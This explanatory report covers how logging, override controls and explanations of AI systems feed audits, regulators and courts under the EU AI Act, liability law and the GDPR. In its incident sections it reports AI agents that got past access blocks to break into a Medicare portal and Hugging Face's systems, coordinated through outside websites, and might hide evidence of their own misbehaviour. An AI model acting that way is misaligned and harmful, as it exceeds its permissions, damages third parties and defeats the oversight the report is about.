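# How Controllability and Explainability Features in AI Systems Relate to Outside Oversight

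## What the technical features and the outside checks are

Controllability and explainability are properties that engineers can build into an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Controllability is the degree to which people can monitor a system, override it, stop it, roll it back to an earlier version or withdraw it from use. Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell people, accurately and in terms they understand, why the system produced an output. Outside oversight is the checking of such systems by people who neither made them nor use them, chiefly auditors, regulators and courts. These overseers depend on the technical features to gather much of their evidence and to put many of their decisions into effect. Companies may build the features poorly or leave them out if nobody outside the company checks.

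The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, requires certain features in systems that it classes as high-risk and empowers public authorities to check for them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current text.

### What each feature lets a person do

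The abilities that make up controllability need different machinery. A loan officer who disagrees with a credit score needs an override, which sets aside one output and leaves the system running. An operator who sees the whole system misbehaving needs a way to stop it. Rollback works only if engineers kept the earlier version. Withdrawal, in the everyday sense, covers two things that the Act separates. The Act's "withdrawal" keeps a system in the supply chain off the market. Its "recall" reaches systems that customers already have, and returns them to the provider, takes them out of service or disables them. (The provider is the organisation that makes a system or puts it on the market; the deployer is the organisation that uses it.)

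Article 14 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, lists five things that a human overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
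- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Only the last two are controls in the ordinary sense. The others concern what the person knows. Controllability and explainability are hard to separate in practice because a loan officer who cannot tell why a score is low has no grounds for using the controls. *Recital 73*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble available on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, also calls for built-in limits, where appropriate, that the system itself cannot override.

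Explainability lets a person correct a mistake, contest a decision or judge whether the reasons were acceptable. It differs from transparency, which Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. A bank could publish every parameter of its scoring model without helping a refused applicant understand why she was refused. If it instead gave her a clear reason but published nothing else, she would have no way to check it. The reason could be wrong, because many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the fact and may misdescribe the model. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to find out what it represents and how it works. Its results may contribute to an explanation, but a researcher can learn a good deal about a model's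 internals without producing anything an applicant could use.

Auditability is the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can have it "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". An auditor with records of 10,000 loan decisions can show that a model refuses one group more often than another with similar finances, without knowing how the model arrives at its scores. Verma and colleagues also consider explainability an important contributor to auditability, so the two are more distinct in definition than in practice. Still, an opaque model with good records may be easier to audit than a simple one whose owner kept none.

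### Who does the checking

An external audit is a systematic check of an AI system against stated claims or rules by a body independent of its maker and user. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's tie to the company. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, a contractor such as a consulting firm audits a client. Third-party auditors have no contract with the developer; they include researchers, journalists, civil society groups and regulators. A contractor has some distance from the company but also has a client to please, and the paper warns of "audit washing", in which the audit serves the client's reputation. Whether a second-party audit counts as external depends on how free the contractor is to report unfavourable findings.

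What an auditor can find also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and often retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers resources beyond the model itself, such as documents, training data, code, incident records and staff. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats black-box access as the minimum and argues that the right level depends on the behaviour being examined. Hartmann and colleagues consider black-box access alone insufficient for outside auditors.

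Auditors usually have no power to compel anything, but they can publish their findings, report them to a client or pass them to someone with authority. A regulator is a public body with legal powers to demand information, order changes and impose penalties. A court settles disputes, including disputes over what a regulator has done, and its orders bind the parties.

Accountability, which these powers make possible, is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. An audit supplies at most part of this. Diakopoulos writes that the information from an audit does not guarantee accountability, because somebody has to understand, use and apply it. A damning report does not make a company more accountable unless a regulator, court or customer acts on it.

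### Four relations between features and overseers

The technical features and the outside checks bear on each other in four ways.

- Features supply evidence to overseers. The provider and deployer produce and keep the material, such as logs (automatic records of what a system received, did and produced, with times and versions) and explanations. Auditors, regulators and courts read it, with whatever access they can negotiate or compel.
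- Features carry out overseers' orders. A regulator or court can order a company to correct or switch off a system, but the company's own staff have to do it, with the controls that they have.
- Overseers check that the features work. An auditor can test whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour or whether a stop button stops anything. A regulator can do the same with legal force behind its requests.
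- Overseers change the incentive to build the features. Regulators do this with fines and conditions for sale, courts with damages, and auditors mostly with publicity.

The case for a link between features and evidence is partly common sense. In *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that opacity can make it hard for regulators to enforce legal requirements. It argued that all types of regulators will find enforcement easier with more information about AI systems and better evaluations of them, but it offered this as a reasonable supposition and did not measure it. More information helps only an authority with the staff to read it, and NTIA also recommended funding that capacity within the federal government.

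### One refused loan

Suppose that in the spring of 2028 a woman applies to a bank in the EU for a €15,000 loan. The bank built its own scoring model, so it is both the provider and the deployer. The model puts her chance of default at 9%, and the bank refuses applicants above 8%. A loan officer could override the score but lets it stand. The log records the time, the model version, her data, the score and the officer's name.

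She asks the bank to explain its decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal database entry, notes that people affected by decisions based on credit-scoring systems can obtain an explanation under Article 86 of the Act and complain to an authority under Article 85. The bank tells her that her short employment history counted most against her. This gives her some evidence, which she can use to correct an error in her file, but she cannot find out whether it accurately describes how the model made the decision.

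Researchers at a consumer group enter hundreds of invented profiles into the bank's online quote tool, changing one detail at a time. The length of employment barely affects the provisional answer, while the postcode affects it a great deal. These results, obtained with only black-box access, cast doubt on the bank's explanation but don't prove it false, since the quote tool may run a simpler model than the one that scored her. The researchers would need the bank's records to settle the question, but the Act gives researchers and civil society no right of access to data, as Hartmann and colleagues complained. They publish their results anyway, which gives the bank a new reason to improve its explanations.

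The complaint and the published test both reach the regulator. According to Osborne Clarke's text, this is the national financial supervisor when a financial institution uses a high-risk AI system in direct connection with its financial services, unless the member state picks another authority. The supervisor can legally demand the bank's documents and logs. It finds that the postcode gained its weight in a January model update, and that officers overrode the model three times in 20,000 refusals. So few overrides could mean that the model was nearly always right, or that the officers were accepting its scores without checking them. The supervisor will have to interview the officers to find out.

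If the supervisor concludes that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must require the bank to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. To comply, the bank depends on its own controls. It can go back to the December version if its engineers kept that version and can still run it. Otherwise it must repair the model in a hurry or go back to scoring by hand. The supervisor can also fine the bank. Eduverse puts the maximum fine for most breaches by companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large bank, the cost of keeping old versions and decent logs looks small compared with such a fine.

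Meanwhile the applicant sues. The AI Act gives her no right to damages, so she relies on anti-discrimination law and argues that the postcode served as a proxy for ethnic origin. The court needs the log to establish which version of the model scored her, and it may need an expert to say whether the bank's stated reason was the real one. It can order compensation or a fresh decision. If the bank disputes the supervisor's order, a court will hear that dispute too. If the log had recorded only the score and the date, the courts would have to rely on the bank's own engineers to reconstruct the decision.

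### How the AI Act joins the two sides

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, school admissions, law enforcement and scoring people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud). Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, and an AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by those laws may also be high-risk. Articles 12 to 14 set design duties for both kinds of system that correspond closely to the features described above.

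Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. So a bank has to work out for itself what a useful log of credit scores would contain.

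Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Verma and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Pavlidis, observe that the Act gives no specific techniques or enforcement mechanisms for achieving explainability in audits. The required information is also meant only for deployers, so a bank that builds and uses its own model both provides and receives it.

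Article 14, on human oversight, lets the provider either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must show that it meets these requirements, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider performs the assessment alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches the documentation. For a bank, complying with financial-services rules on internal governance counts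 as meeting most of the quality management system requirements.

Article 43 requires notified bodies, the independent assessors that member states designate, only for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied official technical standards and for products where the relevant product law calls for an outside assessor. Other biometric providers may choose whether to use one. Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as external auditors of high-risk systems in hiring, education and government services, but Article 43 does not support that description. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the remaining uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

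Critics think self-assessment leaves too much to the company. Hartmann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Edwards's argument that self-assessment does not provide sufficient oversight, even with monitoring after sale, and they repeat a question from the literature about who audits the internal auditors. They also point out that conformity assessment aims at compliance, whereas researchers and civil society groups look for harm. A scoring model could satisfy every requirement on paper and still treat some applicants badly in a way that no requirement covers. However, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years, so a supervisor can later use the records of a careless self-assessment.

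The supervisors are mostly national. Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, the Act's term for the body that checks systems already on the market or in use. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through this authority, and can ask it to organise technical testing if the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Financial supervisors remain responsible for banks' credit models.

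Much of this is not yet in operation. The design duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. National Law Review, a legal news site, lists credit assessment among the uses affected. For systems in Annex I products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The standards matter because the law presumes that a system conforms if its provider follows them. Until December 2027, a bank that refuses a loan by algorithm may owe records or reasons under banking or data protection law, but not under Articles 12 to 14.

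## Logs and incident records, and who is held responsible after harm

Before a regulator or court can decide who is responsible for a harm, someone has to establish what happened. This was fairly simple in the loan case, because the system only produced a score. AI agents are harder to investigate. These systems, usually built on language models, work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a payment program. One task can involve thousands of actions on computers that belong to several organisations.

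Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to refund overcharged customers, and the agent pays €4,000 to a customer who is owed €400. The error could have come from the model, the bank's instructions, the payment software or an employee who approved the payment. Investigators can tell which only if the log is detailed enough.

### What an agent's log must hold

To reconstruct an action, an investigator needs at least:

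- the exact version of the model and its settings, so that someone can run the same model again
- the instructions, which include the bank's standing orders, the particular request and any file or web page that the agent read along the way, since outside text can steer it too
- each tool call (a command that the agent sends to another program), with its time, exact content and the reply
- the permissions at that moment, such as which accounts the agent could reach and how much it could pay without asking
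- human approvals: who gave them, when, and what that person saw on the screen

The investigator puts these records on one timeline and looks for the first point at which the amount is wrong. If the amount is €400 in the customer's file but €4,000 in the tool call, the model made the error. If it is €400 in both, the error probably arose in the payment software. If the permissions show that the bank let the agent pay up to €10,000 although the provider had recommended a limit of €500, the bank shares responsibility for a model error that the lower limit would have stopped. Without a record of the approval screen, the employee may be blamed for an error she had no chance to see.

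Running the model again can't replace the record of the run that did the damage, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same instructions might produce the right payment 99 times and the wrong one once. Repeated runs can show how often the error occurs, which helps in judging whether the provider should have caught it in testing. A log may also include the model's written reasoning, but this is weaker evidence of why the agent acted than the tool calls are of what it did.

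Many companies keep poorer records than this. Verma and colleagues list the lack of effective logging as one of the obstacles to auditing AI. They add that developers often work on several projects at once and see documentation as time-consuming and optional.

### How to detect changes to a log

The organisation that keeps a log often has the most to lose from its contents, so engineers can make the log tamper-evident, meaning that an outsider can detect later changes. The usual method relies on a digest, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing even one character gives a different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to produce a second text with the same digest.

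In a tamper-evident log, each record contains the digest of the previous record. Real digests are much longer than the invented four-character ones in this example.

| Record | Event | Digest of the record before | Digest of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent requests a payment of €4,000 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:03, employee approves the payment | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 10:04, payment program sends €4,000 | b93a | 4d07 |

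Suppose someone at the bank later changes the amount in record 1 to €400. The digest of record 1 becomes 52f8, which no longer matches the 7c1e in record 2. He can write 52f8 into record 2, but this changes the digest of record 2, so he has to alter record 3 as well. A person who controls the whole log can do this in a moment. The chain is useful only if the bank regularly gives the latest digest to somebody outside its control, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. If the bank sent 4d07 to an outsider that evening, an auditor can recompute the chain months later and check whether it still ends in 4d07.

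A match proves that nobody has altered, removed or inserted anything in those three records since that evening, but not that the bank recorded everything correctly. The chain would still pass the check if the agent had made a second payment through a program that nobody had connected to the log, or if the software had recorded a wrong amount. To find such omissions and errors, an auditor has to compare the log with records that someone else keeps, such as the statements of the bank that received the money. Agents may also hide evidence of their own misbehaviour. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, recommended that developers treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

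### Who keeps the logs and who can demand them

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging but does not require the log to be tamper-evident. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial-services law already requires. The storage duties start on the same dates as the logging duty.

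Because of the words "under its control", the evidence can be split between the provider and the deployer. When the provider runs the model on its own servers and the deployer uses it over the internet, the provider may hold the inputs and outputs while the deployer holds the approvals. Someone investigating the €4,000 refund would need records from both.

Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under EU product liability law, an injured person generally has three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A company that keeps logs only for the minimum period can therefore lawfully delete them before the victim sues. Data protection law also encourages early deletion, because it forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need. A bank can reduce the conflict between keeping logs and deleting personal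 data by storing customers' details separately and putting only their digests in the chain, so that it can erase the details without breaking the chain.

An outsider's access to the log depends on their role. A competent authority can obtain it from the provider with a reasoned request under Article 21, and Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate with authorities. A claimant usually has to ask a court, but can also request their own personal data under data protection law, which may cover some of the entries about them. An auditor with no contract needs the company's consent.

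### Reporting serious incidents

An authority can't ask for the log of an incident that it has never heard of. Article 73 of the Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

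- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did, and within 15 days of learning of it at the latest. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, engineers hurrying to repair a model might destroy the best evidence of what was wrong with it.

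The outer reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report any. For example, a bank that never tests its credit model for discrimination will not learn that it has something to report.

A breach in Australia in June 2026 shows how long it can take to become aware of an incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue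 of AI failures, the agent got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

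83 days passed between the breach and the email. For about the first 54, OpenAI apparently had the relevant records but had not found the incident in them. It then waited about four weeks to tell the agency. A requirement to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident would have shortened only the second delay. Better monitoring might have shortened the first, since an agent that breaks into a government server leaves traces that software could flag the same day.

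The EU's reporting duty probably would not have covered such a breach. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, so the harm might not have been serious enough to meet the Act's definition. The agent was also internal, and OpenAI had not put it on the market. At first, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word for much of this, because the assurance about patient records came from the company's own review, although it offered to provide supporting evidence.

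Australia's government responded with plans for a new law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". A planned regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to the criminal law. One suggested offence would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. To prove this offence, a prosecutor would need records of the company's precautions as well as of the agent's actions. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

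The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of investigating serious incidents. The government would still have to find them even if every company reported on time.

### What outsiders could learn about agent incidents

A larger breach in July 2026 better shows what outsiders can find out. OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. METR investigated the breach together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, argued that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

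TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face, the victim, recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July. A victim's logs cover only what reached its own servers, so they usually can't establish how many agents were involved or what instructions they had. METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. METR and Redwood also acknowledged that their findings were limited, including on earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

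Other outsiders worked from public traces. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, six independent investigators helped identify ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. Investigators don't need anyone's permission to gather this kind of evidence, but they can find it only where agents leave traces in public.

METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to examine the incident. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with the company's consent. They added that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, like the one that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*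 describes a proposal that relies less on new law, in which companies would track all incidents and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To find out why the agents misbehaved, these researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data, because a log of actions seldom shows why a model tends to act a certain way.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. The true number is probably higher, because the list can include only cases that somebody noticed and described.

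### Who pays

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the same hearing, argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he wants to hold developers to product-liability standards. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) explains that the group is suing under the state's computer-access law and wants an order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

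Courts have more experience with cars. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. According to the news site Electrek, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, turned on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The Model S ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

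The plaintiffs needed the car's recorded data to show what Autopilot had done in the last seconds before the crash. Tesla told them the data did not exist. The plaintiffs then hired a self-described hacker to decode a chip from the wrecked car. He found the data, The Spokesman-Review reports, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. In October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports.

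In August 2025, the jury had already found McGee mostly to blame but held Tesla responsible as well. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts Tesla's share at $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and notes that Tesla had previously succeeded in putting the full blame on drivers. It is hard to say how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. The data helped to reconstruct the crash, but the fact that they had been missing may also have angered the jury. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla took the second view, complaining that the opposing lawyers had "led the jury astray" with prejudicial and irrelevant evidence that the company had hidden or lost data.

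Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive damages are excessive. The court could accept both arguments without changing a company's duty to hand over its data.

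### How EU law treats missing evidence

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* got the data because they had the chip and someone who could read it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes claimants less dependent on such luck. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not negligent, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

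Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence consists of very long logs.

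Article 10 says what follows when the evidence is missing or nobody can make sense of it. A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

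The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving her case even after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. She must still show that what she wants presumed is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

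Under these rules, a manufacturer in Tesla's position that withheld crash data would risk a presumption that its system was defective. But a court can sanction a failure to disclose only if the evidence exists, and a manufacturer that falsely says it has none may still avoid the presumption unless somebody finds a copy. Logging duties make this kind of denial riskier because, according to the preamble, the presumption for breaking a safety rule also covers a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a provider that claims its high-risk system never recorded anything could therefore be admitting to a breach that supports a presumption of defect.

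A provider that recorded everything and deleted the logs after six months is in a better position, since it may have broken no rule. The deletion helps the provider if the logs would have proved a defect, but hurts it if they would have cleared the system, because it can no longer use them to rebut a presumption. Providers therefore have a reason to keep logs well beyond the minimum period if they trust their systems, and to delete them once that period ends if they have doubts.

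The directive also leaves out many harms that AI systems cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Services Australia could not have used such a law against OpenAI. The woman who was refused a loan could not have used it either, because discrimination and purely financial loss do not count by themselves. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

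The loan applicant can, however, rely on a different presumption. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, if she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination based on ethnic origin, the bank must prove that there was none. The consumer group's postcode test might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the bank, which would then need a detailed log to defend itself.

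## Explanations of single decisions and how an outsider can check them

A detailed log can show that the bank's model gave the loan applicant a 9% chance of default, but it seldom shows why. To find a reason, the bank usually has to run a second program that alters details of her data and records how the model's output changes. Several such programs exist, and they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

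### How a program produces a reason

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the model with a much simpler one that only has to be right near one applicant. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out the procedure. The program:

1. invents people who resemble the applicant, by making random changes to her data
2. asks the model for a decision on each of them
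3. gives each invented person a weight that shrinks with distance from the applicant
4. fits a linear formula to the weighted decisions, with a penalty that pushes minor coefficients to zero
5. reports the features with the largest coefficients as the reasons

The usual weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the applicant and σ is a number chosen by whoever runs the program. A small σ gives almost no weight to anyone but close neighbours. Suppose the predicted risk falls steeply over the first two years in a job and then levels off. For an applicant with three years, a small σ gives employment almost no importance, because the predicted risk barely changes near three years. A large σ also gives weight to people with one year, so employment may become the main reason. Both explanations are accurate for the range they cover. The program also generates the invented people at random,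 so two runs with the same settings can give different explanations.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing joint earnings among players. Here the players are the applicant's features, and the earnings are the gap between her score and the average score. The program adds her features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. These changes depend on the order in which the features are added, so a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

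Suppose a model uses only employment history and postcode, and the average predicted risk is 5%. The applicant's employment history alone would raise the prediction to 6%, her postcode alone would raise it to 7%, and both together raise it to 9%. If employment history is added first, it contributes 1 percentage point and the postcode contributes 3. If the postcode is added first, each contributes 2. The averages are 1.5 points for employment history and 2.5 for the postcode, which add up to the 4-point difference between her prediction and the average. A model can't normally run with a feature missing, so the program substitutes values from other people. Somebody has to choose this reference group, and a different choice can change the contributions.

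A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with four years in your job instead of two, you would have got the loan". It is probably the most useful kind of explanation for someone who wants to apply again. For a model h and an applicant x, the nearest counterfactual is the point x′ closest to x for which h(x′) differs from h(x). But "closest" has no natural meaning when one feature is in years and another in euros, so the result depends on how the programmer scales them.

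### What the law asks for

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. CK asked for the logic behind the assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the grounds for the refusal.

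A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor in her case, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court whether the law required the agency to disclose all of this.

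In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person subject to an automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles that it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

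If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the person must receive enough information to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or explicitly state such a right. An explanation of the procedure "actually applied" must be true, but CK may still depend on an authority or a court to check whether it is.

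Two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade association that it would apply the judgment at once. In its view, a general description of the scoring method will probably not be enough. The explanation must address the individual's own case, and a company that fails to provide it risks a fine.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that an agency's credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank that scores its own applicants would find it hard to argue that a loan officer made the decision if its officers had overridden the model only three times in 20,000 refusals.

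The EU AI Act's *Article 86* avoids this difficulty because it covers any decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

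It is unclear whether she can use it yet. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and in Osborne Clarke's copy, the July amendment does not postpone Article 86. But it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no Annex III system is high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 until December 2027. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework" for high-risk systems, which fits the bank's reading.

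American lenders have a simpler duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, confirmed that this duty also applies to lenders that use complex algorithms, but the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders may not tick reasons on the agency's sample form if those reasons fail to identify the real ones accurately and specifically. Circulars are only policy statements, so withdrawing one does not remove the duty in the Act. Lenders do lose guidance on how specific a reason must be when it comes from a model with hundreds of inputs.

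### What explanations add to an honest audit

A refused applicant sees one explanation, but an auditor may be able to collect many and use them to test the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how much work this could save. In the paper, an auditor wants to know whether a particular feature, such as a postcode, affects a model's decisions. She can submit any invented applicant and receives a decision and an explanation for each one. She knows what type of model the provider uses but not its weights, and at first she can assume that all the answers are true.

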